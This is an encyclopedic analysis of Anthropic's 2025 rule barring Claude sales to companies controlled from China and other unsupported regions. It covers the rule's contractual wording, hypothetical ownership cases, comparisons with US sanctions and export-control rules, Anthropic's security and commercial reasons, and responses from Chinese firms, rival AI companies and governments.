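# Anthropic's 2025 ban on Claude sales to Chinese-controlled companies

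## What does the rule say, and which companies does it shut out?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models that answer questions, write text and computer code, and carry out longer tasks for users. On 4 September 2025 the company stopped selling to businesses controlled from China, or from any other country where it does not offer Claude, wherever those businesses operate. Until then Anthropic had restricted sales by the customer's location. The new restriction, the ownership rule, is based on who owns or controls the customer.

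Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to people who use the company's own apps, such as the chatbot Claude.ai and the programming tool Claude Code, and to businesses whose software sends requests to Claude through the API. It also applies to customers who get Claude through cloud providers or authorised resellers, and to anyone who uses another company's product with Claude built into it.

When Anthropic announced the ownership rule, it cited the Chinese state's legal power over Chinese companies and distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The rule is a private company's term of sale, but Anthropic also campaigns for strong export controls, which are government rules that forbid companies to send certain goods or technology abroad or make them get a licence first.

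### The location rule and the gap in it

The older restriction was one sentence. Anthropic's terms for customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud allowed buyers and the people they served to use the model only "in the countries and regions Anthropic currently supports" (Anthropic, 2024). An earlier version of Anthropic's general business terms has the same sentence.

Anthropic lists the supported countries and regions on a help page, *Where can I access Claude?*, which had more than 170 entries in the spring of 2026, including Singapore, Ireland and Taiwan. Any place not on the list is unsupported, and mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea are not on it. Sputnik's *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency, names Belarus, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen as also missing. The list also omits countries that few people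 would call adversaries of the United States, such as Ethiopia. Anthropic's announcement of the ownership rule was mostly about China, but as written, the rule applies to an Ethiopian-owned trading company in Dubai just as it does to a Chinese-owned one.

The location rule covered only customers and users in unsupported regions, so a Chinese group could register a subsidiary in Singapore, have it open an account, and stay within the terms as long as the people using Claude were also in Singapore. Staff in Shanghai who used the account would break the rule, but Anthropic's customer would still be a Singaporean company. Anthropic's 4 September announcement, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), acknowledged that companies from restricted regions were still getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled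 by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* relayed a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were used to get around controls and acquire US technology.

### The wording of September 2025

The new restriction bars companies and organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control from jurisdictions" where Anthropic does not permit its products, "regardless of where they operate". This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

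Press reports tended to mention majority ownership and leave out control. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025), for instance, described a restriction on any company with majority owners from countries such as China. Anthropic's rule is broader, because it also covers a company with a smaller Chinese stake if that stake carries control. Most of the hard cases arise because Anthropic did not define control in the announcement or explain how to calculate an indirect stake.

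### The wording in force since 12 November 2026

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its Usage Policy, to take effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules and directed readers to the Supported Regions Policy, the separate document that sets out who may use Claude and where.

On 11 November Russian Telegram channels and news sites began reporting that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), in the Russian business daily Kommersant, said the key change was a bar on companies majority-controlled from unsupported countries, but noted that Anthropic presented it as a clarification in its own documents. It also reported that the restriction covers Claude.ai, Claude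 Code, the API, and models sold through cloud platforms and resellers. Sputnik reported a complete ban and did not mention any earlier rule.

The independent Russian outlet Meduza thought the reported Claude ban was not news. For *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), its journalists used Anthropic's archive of past versions to compare the regions page of 12 May 2026 with the November version, and found them identical. Anthropic had told readers in October that it had updated the page.

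Meduza is right on the main point. What Kommersant called the key change was fourteen months old. But the comparison reaches back only to May 2026, and the wording in force by then, as reporters paraphrase it, is more detailed than the announcement of September 2025. By Meduza's account three groups may not use Claude:

- people physically in an unsupported region
- companies registered in an unsupported region, and their employees, even when those employees are in a supported one
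- companies in which people or organisations from unsupported regions hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly

EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) describes the restriction slightly differently, as applying to any entity that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there.

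The September 2025 announcement described ownership by companies and did not mention employees or individual shareholders. Anthropic may have added those two points between September 2025 and May 2026, or the full policy may have included them from the start and the announcement, as a summary, left them out. Meduza's headline dates the rule to the previous year, which is reliable for the ownership rule as a whole but less so for these two details.

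The wording on employees affects people such as an engineer in Berlin who works for a Moscow bank. Under the location rule alone she could use Claude, because Germany is supported. Under the wording Meduza describes she cannot, at least for her job. It is less clear whether she could use a private subscription she pays for herself, because neither Meduza nor Sputnik distinguishes work from private use. Her citizenship makes no difference on either account, so a Russian citizen in Berlin who works for a German company remains eligible. A separate US government directive of June 2026, by contrast, barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

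### How the terms of service make it binding

The rule binds customers through their contract with Anthropic, not through a website announcement. Section D.2 of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which business customers accept, lets customers and their users use the services only in compliance with the Supported Regions Policy. The contract incorporates that policy by reference, so the policy's words count as part of the contract. Individual subscribers accept the same condition in Anthropic's consumer terms.

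The phrase "and its users" extends the restriction to users, whom the Commercial Terms define as the customer's own customers and end users. On a plain reading, an American software firm that builds Claude into its product must deny that product to people in China and to a Chinese-controlled company in Dublin. The firm would need to know who owns its clients, which many software sellers never ask.

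If Anthropic reasonably believes that a customer is breaking section D.2, it may suspend access without first proving the breach, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses from the suspension. To end the contract for a material breach, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice, and the customer can prevent termination by curing the breach in that time, for example by changing its ownership. But Anthropic may also end any contract on 30 days' notice without a reason, so a customer that wins an argument about the meaning of "control" could still lose its account a month later. Disputes that informal talks don't resolve go to arbitration, in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and in San Francisco for everyone else.

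The contract sets no fine for breaching the regions policy. Customers must cover Anthropic's legal costs for breaches of the Usage Policy and some other provisions, but not for breaches of the regions policy. Customers also do not declare their shareholders when they sign. Their warranties cover their authority to enter the contract, their own corporate rules and their rights in the material they submit. Anthropic can ask for information to verify a customer's identity, and since April 2026 it has required some users to show a government ID, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

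A different clause, D.4, forbids every customer to train competing AI models on Claude or to resell access without approval. The ban on training competitors was also in the 2024 terms, so distillation by any customer was a breach of contract before the ownership rule existed. The ownership rule lets Anthropic refuse a customer because of who owns it, without waiting for a breach.

### Five ownership cases

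The cases below are invented, and the answers are readings of the text. None of them is a ruling by Anthropic.

Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 70% of a firm in Dublin. The rule bars the holding company because a company headquartered in China owns more than half of it. Whether the Dublin firm also counts as majority-owned depends on how indirect ownership is calculated. Multiplying the stakes (0.6 × 0.7) gives the Shanghai company an economic interest of 42%, which is below the threshold. Following control step by step gives a majority at each link, since the Shanghai company can appoint the holding company's board, and the holding company can appoint the Dublin firm's board. Anthropic did not say which method "indirectly" refers to, but the general test bars the Dublin firm either way because its ownership structure subjects it to control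 from China.

It is less clear whether the rule covers a joint venture in which a Chinese and a French company hold 50% each. Exactly half is not "more than 50%", so the stated case does not apply. The general test depends on control, and here each partner can block decisions but neither can impose them. Some bodies of law treat a power to block as control and others do not, and Anthropic does not define the term. If a side agreement gave the Chinese partner the casting vote, the ban would probably apply.

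Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30% of a firm in Malaysia, and Malaysian investors own the rest. If the Chinese stakes count together, they total 60% and the firm is barred. The plural in "owned … by companies headquartered in unsupported regions" favours adding them up, and so does Anthropic's reasoning, since Chinese law could put pressure on both shareholders at once. But the plural could also be ordinary grammar, with each owner measured separately. Adding the stakes is the better reading, though the wording doesn't require it. It would also have an odd result if one 30% owner were Chinese and the other Russian, because owners in unsupported regions would hold a majority even though no single country had control.

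The case is easier when a Chinese company holds 45% of another company's shares but most of its votes. This is common where a company issues some shares with ten votes and others with one. The stake is below the threshold, but control through voting shares is a very direct example of the general test, so the text shuts out the controlled company. The Commercial Terms support this reading. Under section M.6, the word "including" is not limiting, so a stated example does not narrow the general words around it. Under the same section, neither side counts as the drafter, so a customer loses the usual argument that a court should read unclear wording against the party that wrote it.

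The last case is a start-up in Singapore whose founder, a Chinese citizen living there, owns 55%, while American funds own the other 45%. Under the stated case of September 2025 the company is eligible, because its majority owner is a person and the clause concerns companies. It is probably eligible under the general test too, since the founder exercises control from Singapore. The answer is less certain under the 2026 wording, and the two paraphrases of that wording differ on the point that decides it. EconoTimes refers to people "there", in the unsupported region, which would not cover this founder, while Meduza refers to people "from" unsupported regions, which could cover her. If she moved back to Shenzhen and kept her shares, the company would be ineligible under either paraphrase.

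Many start-ups of this kind register their parent company in the Cayman Islands for the convenience of foreign investors, and Anthropic's help page does not list the islands. A literal test of where a company is incorporated would exclude such a parent, whoever owned it. But Anthropic may well treat the islands, a British territory, as part of the United Kingdom, which is on the list.

An American manufacturer with an office in Shanghai keeps its access to Claude, though its Shanghai staff may not use it there. The rule does not affect a European company in which a passive Chinese shareholder owns 20%.

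### How the US government draws the same line

American officials have dealt with these questions for longer and in more detail. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs US sanctions, keeps a list of people and organisations whose property Americans must freeze. Its 50 Percent Rule, in its present form since August 2014, extends the freeze to any entity in which listed owners have a combined stake of 50% or more, directly or indirectly. If a listed company owns at least half of a second company, the second company's holdings count in full, not in proportion to the listed company's stake. Control without ownership does not trigger the rule, but the office advises caution in such cases and can add the company itself to the list.

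If every Chinese owner in the invented cases were on the sanctions list, the Treasury's method would give a definite answer for each case.

| Case | Anthropic's text | Treasury's 50 Percent Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of 60% and 70% | Barred, through the general test | Blocked |
| 50-50 joint venture | Open | Blocked |
| Two owners with 30% each | Probably barred | Blocked |
| 45% with voting control | Barred | Not blocked automatically |
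| Founder abroad with 55% | Probably allowed in 2025, uncertain in 2026 | Blocked |

On 29 September 2025, 25 days after Anthropic's announcement, the Commerce Department adopted the Treasury's ownership threshold in its Affiliates Rule. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, keeps the Entity List, its main list of restricted foreign buyers. Licence requirements for listed companies had not applied automatically to their legally separate subsidiaries, but the Affiliates Rule extended them to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50% or more. After a trade truce between Washington and Beijing, the bureau suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. Any extension of the suspension would appear in the Federal Register.

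Both government rules start from a list of names. If a Chinese furniture maker is on neither list, its subsidiary in Vietnam can buy most American goods freely. Anthropic's rule starts from the country where the owner has its headquarters, so the same subsidiary cannot buy Claude.

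## Why did Anthropic adopt the rule, and how does it fit its wider position on China?

Anthropic gave its reasons for the ownership rule in one paragraph of the September 2025 announcement. Set out as an argument, they are:

- Companies under the control of authoritarian states such as China face legal requirements that can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.
- Such companies find it hard to resist that pressure wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer, so the problem extends to subsidiaries abroad.
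- Those subsidiaries could use Claude to build products that end up serving military or intelligence services. They could also use it to improve their own AI models through distillation, and to compete worldwide with American and allied companies.

If all this is true, a rule based only on the customer's location lets through some of the customers that worry Anthropic most. The company cited no statute and described no incident, so evidence for it has to come from other sources.

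### What Chinese law can compel

The most relevant statute is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges "any organization or citizen" to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help. Article 16 allows their officers, with the required papers, to enter restricted places, question people and examine files. Article 17 allows them to requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if it amounts to a crime.

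The law also sets limits on the agencies. Article 8 requires them to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations, Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets, and Article 27 gives everyone the right to report abuses. Murray Scot Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) found little in these limits that a company could use. The law does not define "intelligence work", gives nobody an explicit right to refuse, and has no procedure for halting an improper demand. It punishes obstruction without distinguishing it from a failure to help.

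A May 2017 draft of the law listed enterprises among those with a duty to assist, but the final text mentions only "organizations". Tanner thought the drafters had been made to soften the law, though he doubted that foreign businesses would gain much from the change. Hanna Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's National Knowledge Centre on China, reads the change as a deliberate choice of a word that covers every kind of organisation. Carlsson's reading is more natural, since a company is an organisation in any ordinary sense.

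Carlsson also thinks the law made little practical difference inside China, because the party-state's power and long custom already made it hard for companies and citizens to refuse the authorities. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* describes the law as the first official authorisation of intelligence in the People's Republic, although the country had already run intelligence services for decades.

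So the claim that Beijing can compel a Chinese company to help is well founded, though the text of the law doesn't show how often Beijing makes such demands of private companies. The law is also four years older than Anthropic, so it cannot explain why Anthropic adopted the rule in September 2025.

### Whether the pressure reaches subsidiaries abroad

Article 10 allows the agencies to work "at home and abroad", but the duty to help them is in other articles. The law does not specify whether a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent must cooperate. Tanner noted that the duties are not confined to Chinese organisations, but he was mainly concerned with firms operating inside China.

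Carlsson infers that the law can be read as covering the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents, because a company's nationality generally depends on where its parent has its seat or does most of its business. The law also covers a foreign company's branch in China, but not its parent abroad. Carlsson points out that obeying a Chinese intelligence request may be illegal in the country where the subsidiary operates.

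In practice, Beijing may not need legal jurisdiction over the subsidiary. The parent can give it instructions or replace its managers with Chinese citizens, whose personal duty to cooperate still applies abroad. The authorities can also pressure people who have family or property in China. Anthropic's claim therefore describes Beijing's leverage better than it describes the law, and it gives the company a good reason to ask who controls a customer, because Beijing can apply pressure through the parent.

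But some of that leverage doesn't depend on ownership. A German-owned company whose engineers have relatives in China faces part of the same pressure, and Anthropic will sell to it. American companies are exposed too. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned businesses that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals working for US firms in China to assist with intelligence (NCSC 2023).

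### Military use and distillation

A subsidiary under pressure could hand over software it had built with Claude or answers it had collected, or let an intelligence agency use its account. It could not hand over the model itself, because customers use Claude through an account and never hold a copy.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies supply AI to the Chinese military. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that many companies were helping the army with tasks ranging from designing underwater drones to real-time combat decisions. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says the army has deployed models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Because those models are Chinese, this example also suggests that the army can do some of this work without Claude.

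Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, provided the closest thing to evidence about Claude's own customers in a February 2026 statement about a dispute with the Pentagon. He wrote that some of the companies Anthropic had cut off were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which names companies the Pentagon believes have ties to the Chinese military. Being on the list does not show that a company used Claude for military work.

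Anthropic's argument about distillation would hold even if its claims about Chinese law were wrong, because a Chinese AI company with a subsidiary in Singapore has a commercial reason to distil Claude without any state compulsion. However, this argument justifies a narrower rule. To prevent distillation, Anthropic could refuse to sell to AI developers and their affiliates but still sell to a Chinese-owned shipping line.

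Anthropic's contracts already banned distillation, but the company can enforce that ban only after a competitor has broken it and obtained Claude's answers. Refusing the customer in advance helps prevent this. Anthropic later accused Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude on a large scale.

### Objections to the rule

The most obvious objection to the rule is that it excludes companies because of who owns them, even when nobody suspects them of wrongdoing. Anthropic's best reply is that it often cannot judge conduct in time, because the early stages of distillation can look like heavy ordinary use, and that a company that is harmless today may receive an order from Beijing next year. Both points are reasonable, but Anthropic could accept them and still allow exceptions, as governments do when they grant licences under export controls. It announced no procedure for doing so.

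A related criticism concerns Anthropic's use of the word "authoritarian" for the regimes it wanted to keep out. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that authoritarianism is internal to a country, and that the relevant question is whether the country is aggressive towards others. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need enough capability to defend themselves, but considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination.

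Anthropic's *2028* partly answers Bauschard's question about domination. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had it. This is a concrete danger from even a short lead in one field, but it does not answer the question about domination in general.

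Another objection is that a barred company can buy a similar model elsewhere. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to have extended its ban to Chinese-owned companies abroad. He presented this as a credit to the company, but it also meant that customers Anthropic turned away could go to its American competitors.

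The rule denies Chinese-owned companies Claude but not other American AI. It could still matter if Claude is better than the alternatives at some tasks, or if competitors copy the rule. In Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), an AFP report, the lawyer Nicholas Cook expected the rule to raise the question of whether others should follow. Amodei has long hoped to influence the industry in this way. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls it a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and competition for staff and customers pushes the others to match it.

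### Commercial motives and the cost in revenue

Anthropic listed global competition with American and allied companies among its concerns, and it is one of those companies. Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing made a similar point about Amodei's later proposals, saying that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

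But the rule also cost Anthropic money. An executive told the Financial Times that it would affect revenue by an amount in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor. The press accounts do not make clear whether this was an annual figure. If it was, the loss was noticeable but bearable, since $200 million to $300 million would have been about 4 to 6% of the annualised revenue of more than $5 billion that Anthropic had just reported. In his February 2026 statement, Amodei put the sum at several hundred million dollars. Both figures come from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it had made a sacrifice.

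Cook thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest, because US providers already faced barriers in the Chinese market and many Chinese groups were choosing local AI. But the executive's estimate suggests that Chinese-controlled companies were spending a good deal on Claude.

The lost revenue suggests that the rule wasn't simply a way to make money, at least in the short run. Anthropic may still have had a longer-term commercial motive, since a company can sensibly give up some sales to avoid training its future competitors. But its American rivals had the same motive, and according to Chhabra, none of them had adopted an equivalent rule three months later. Most likely, Anthropic's security views and commercial interests both favored the rule, and it held those security views more strongly than its competitors did.

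### Anthropic's campaign for chip controls

Those views were on record well before September 2025. That January, DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks at a much lower reported cost. Many commentators concluded that US controls on advanced chips had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

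In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued the opposite. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability was falling about fourfold a year, so DeepSeek's cheaper model was roughly on trend. He wrote that companies spent the savings on training smarter models, so demand for chips kept rising. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might supply tens of thousands of chips but would struggle to supply millions, he argued, so well-enforced controls could determine whether China had such systems at the same time as the United States.

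The essay also contains an early version of the reasoning behind the ownership rule. Amodei wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, but that they were "beholden to an authoritarian government". He took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models, but eight months later Anthropic cited distillation as one of its reasons for the rule.

In March 2025 Anthropic also sent the White House recommendations for a national AI plan, including tighter chip controls, national-security testing of AI models and a large expansion of electricity supply for AI. The September announcement of the ownership rule ends with the same three requests.

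At the end of April 2025, Anthropic published a paper on the Biden administration's planned limits on chip exports. The paper mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told CNBC in response that American companies should innovate instead of telling tall tales. It added that China had half the world's AI researchers and that the United States could not win by manipulating regulators.

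Nvidia had sales to lose, and later events supported Anthropic's position on smuggling. *2028* cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others, whom prosecutors accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. If prosecutors are right, the case is also awkward for Amodei's earlier argument that $1 billion of trade could be hidden but $10 billion would be hard to hide, because this one scheme reached a quarter of the larger figure.

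Anthropic kept up the campaign when the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China. In December 2025 Chhabra had urged the Senate to resist such sales. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported that Amodei compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" at Davos in January 2026. Two months earlier Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026*, so Amodei was criticising a prospective investor. Like the ownership rule, chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

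### How chip controls and model restrictions work together

In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic says Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones in two ways. They get computing power by smuggling chips or renting them in data centres abroad, and they benefit from American models by distilling them and using them in their own research.

Restricting only chips or only access to Claude would leave a laboratory another way to improve its models. If it lacks the chips to develop a new ability from scratch, it can copy part of that ability from another developer's model, a technique called distillation. If it has the chips, it can build a strong model without Claude. Anthropic argues that the two restrictions also reinforce each other, because distillation requires computing power and is therefore less effective when chips are scarce.

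Ownership matters for access to both chips and Claude. *2028* cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese groups Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. US law at the time covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Access to Claude through a foreign subsidiary was a similar gap. Anthropic could close that one itself by changing its terms, but it had to persuade the government to close the one for chips.

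The rule is in tension with Anthropic's call in *2028* for the United States to spread American AI around the world so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese systems. A Chinese-owned company in Malaysia that loses Claude may well turn to a Chinese model. Chhabra answered in the Senate that powering Chinese platforms with American models would be worse, because it would cover their weaknesses until they were strong enough to push American companies out. He compared this to the competition over 5G mobile networks. His argument applies much better to a Chinese cloud company that resells AI than to a factory that uses Claude for its paperwork.

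The value of the ownership rule depends partly on how fast AI is advancing. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* discusses a similar argument about chip controls by the former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who say many decisions depend on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or heading for a plateau. If AI is about to improve very quickly, a lead of several months could be decisive and worth losing many customers. If progress is slower, the lost customers and the boost to Chinese suppliers matter more.

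By the autumn of 2026 Amodei was firmly in the first camp. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and he also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Stan reported that the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back. Anthropic argues in *2028* that safety talks have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. That may be so, but China has little reason to welcome a large American lead.

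Amodei maintained this position in *Part 2*, published in November 2026, supporting both coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls". He also backed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### The Gulf investment memo

In July 2025, six weeks before the ownership rule, Wired published a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it. He argued that the Gulf had a great deal of capital and that Anthropic would find it hard to stay at the forefront of AI without it. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund then joined the $13 billion funding round that Anthropic announced two days before the ownership rule.

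Amodei distinguished between taking money from authoritarian governments and giving them the means to build powerful AI. He opposed large AI data centres in the Gulf for the same reason that he opposed chip sales to China, and wanted only financial investment that gave the investors no control. He was consistent on this narrow point, because a minority shareholder gets neither chips nor a say over the model. The ownership rule similarly lets a company with a small, passive Chinese shareholder keep using Claude.

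The memo is harder to reconcile with the September announcement, in which Anthropic spoke of authoritarian regimes in general and of advancing democratic interests. The Emirates and Qatar are monarchies without competitive national elections, yet both are on Anthropic's list of supported countries, and companies their governments own can buy Claude. In practice, the rule treats countries differently based much more on the legal and security risk Anthropic thinks they pose, especially to the United States and its allies, than on how they are governed.

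## How did Chinese companies, rival AI firms and governments respond?

Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had spent 15 years at international firms in China, told AFP in a report published by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that no major US AI company had previously imposed "a formal, public prohibition of this kind". Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, already refused customers inside China, but Anthropic's ban extended this to Chinese-owned customers elsewhere. Semafor overstated the change when it described the ban as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China.

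### Beijing and the Chinese press

The Chinese government said little about the rule. When an AFP reporter asked about it the next day, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that he was not familiar with the specifics, and that China opposes politicising trade and technology and using them as weapons. He did not name Anthropic or announce any countermeasure. This seems to have been a stock answer, since the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 5, 2025*, shows that he used the same opening for an earlier question about Mexican tariffs.

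The Chinese government reacted much more sharply a year later, when the US government accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. On 9 September 2026, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a normal technical and commercial issue and accused the US of suppressing competition.

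The Chinese press had more to say about the rule itself. *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry* (Liang and Hu, 2025), an article in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, argued that the ban would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. It predicted that forward-thinking Chinese companies would not stake their future on American AI when they had domestic models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and that Anthropic would lose revenue and the experience of serving one of the world's largest AI markets. The article also used Nvidia's retort to Anthropic, from their dispute over chip smuggling, to criticize the new rule.

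Some of their evidence is weak. They cite a Reddit post where most commenters thought the ban was good news for Chinese models. They also cite July 2025 rankings in which Chinese open-weight models beat similar products from Google and Meta, but those rankings did not include Claude. The revenue figure they use against Anthropic also weakens their own argument, since Chinese-controlled companies probably would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Claude if domestic models had served them equally well. Their prediction that the ban would help Chinese developers is more plausible, because companies that lost access to Claude would likely spend some of that money on other models.

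### Chinese AI companies

Chinese developers went after those customers within a day. On 5 September 2025 Zhipu, a Beijing company that also trades as Z.ai, offered to move Claude API customers to its GLM-4.5 model. TelecomLive's *China’s AI startup Zhipu offers plan for Claude AI users to migrate* (2025) reported that customers needed only to replace the API's web address. This change sends a program's requests to Zhipu instead of Anthropic, and the program doesn't need rewriting if Zhipu's servers accept the same request format. Customers still have to test whether their products work as well with the new model.

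Alibaba had made a similar offer to OpenAI's customers in 2024, when OpenAI blocked API access from China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. In October 2025, KrASIA's *Anthropic’s China ban seen as low impact* reported that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was also trying to attract displaced Claude users. Analysts told KrASIA they expected the rule to have a limited effect on AI development in China. None of these reports gives the number of customers who switched.

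ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had a harder decision because it was selling Claude to others. Its programming tool Trae, run from Singapore for users outside China, let programmers choose among several companies' models. On 4 November 2025, two months after Anthropic's announcement, users shared an email in which Trae told them it would no longer provide Claude. GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025) reported that the email cited "service adjustments" and that Tencent's programming tool had also dropped Claude. KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic’s Claude models* (2025) and Chang and Hsiao's *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models* both attributed Trae's decision to the ownership rule. This is very likely correct, since the rule describes customers like Trae, a Singaporean service with a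 Chinese parent.

The rule made ByteDance remove Claude from Trae, but the company told users they could still choose two other American models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with the Chinese models Kimi and DeepSeek. By the end of 2025 Trae had more than 6 million registered users, according to ByteDance figures in The Next Web's *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door*. Trae evidently survived the loss of Claude, though the figure doesn't show whether growth slowed.

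In July 2026 Alibaba told its employees to stop using Claude Code after reports that the tool contained hidden code that could flag users who were in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic called the code an experiment begun in March to stop account abuse, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. Anthropic's terms already barred Alibaba because its headquarters are in Hangzhou, so the order makes sense only if some employees were using the tool anyway.

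The Chinese authorities also flagged Claude Code as a back door, a hidden way into a computer system. Cai Peng, a cybersecurity lawyer in Beijing, told The Next Web that he expected more Chinese companies to give up foreign AI tools because of security worries and the country's drive for technological self-reliance. If he is right, Chinese policy will increasingly push companies away from Claude, as Anthropic's rule does.

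### Yao Shunyu's resignation

The announcement also contributed to an Anthropic researcher's decision to leave. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who joined in October 2024 and first worked on research for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resigned on 19 September 2025, fifteen days after the announcement. He started at Google DeepMind ten days later.

In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) wrote that about 40% of his reason for leaving Anthropic was its "anti-china statements", especially a recent public announcement that called China an adversarial nation. Anthropic's announcement of the rule had used the phrase "adversarial nations like China". Yao believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with the statement, but he saw no way to stay. He attributed the other 60% to more complicated reasons, most of which involved internal information he could not disclose. He also wrote that he did not want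 his experience of AI to come from a single laboratory.

In his post, Yao objected to what Anthropic said about China but did not discuss whether the company should sell to Chinese subsidiaries. Anthropic could have adopted the same rule in more neutral language, so the wording of the announcement contributed to his resignation. One resignation is weak evidence of how other staff felt, and Yao's belief about his colleagues' views is only an impression.

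### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did

Cook had expected people to ask whether other companies would follow Anthropic's rule. OpenAI and Google have not. Both restrict access by location, as Anthropic did before September 2025. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries for its API and warns that it may block or suspend accounts that use the API or offer access to it anywhere else. The list differs somewhat from Anthropic's. For example, it includes Afghanistan, which Anthropic's does not.

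In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they served Chinese groups through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Hong Kong. OpenAI said it did not allow direct access from China but did let "certain companies" with Chinese owners use its tools elsewhere, according to the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore. That wording suggests that OpenAI selects among these customers, but it has not published any criteria for doing so.

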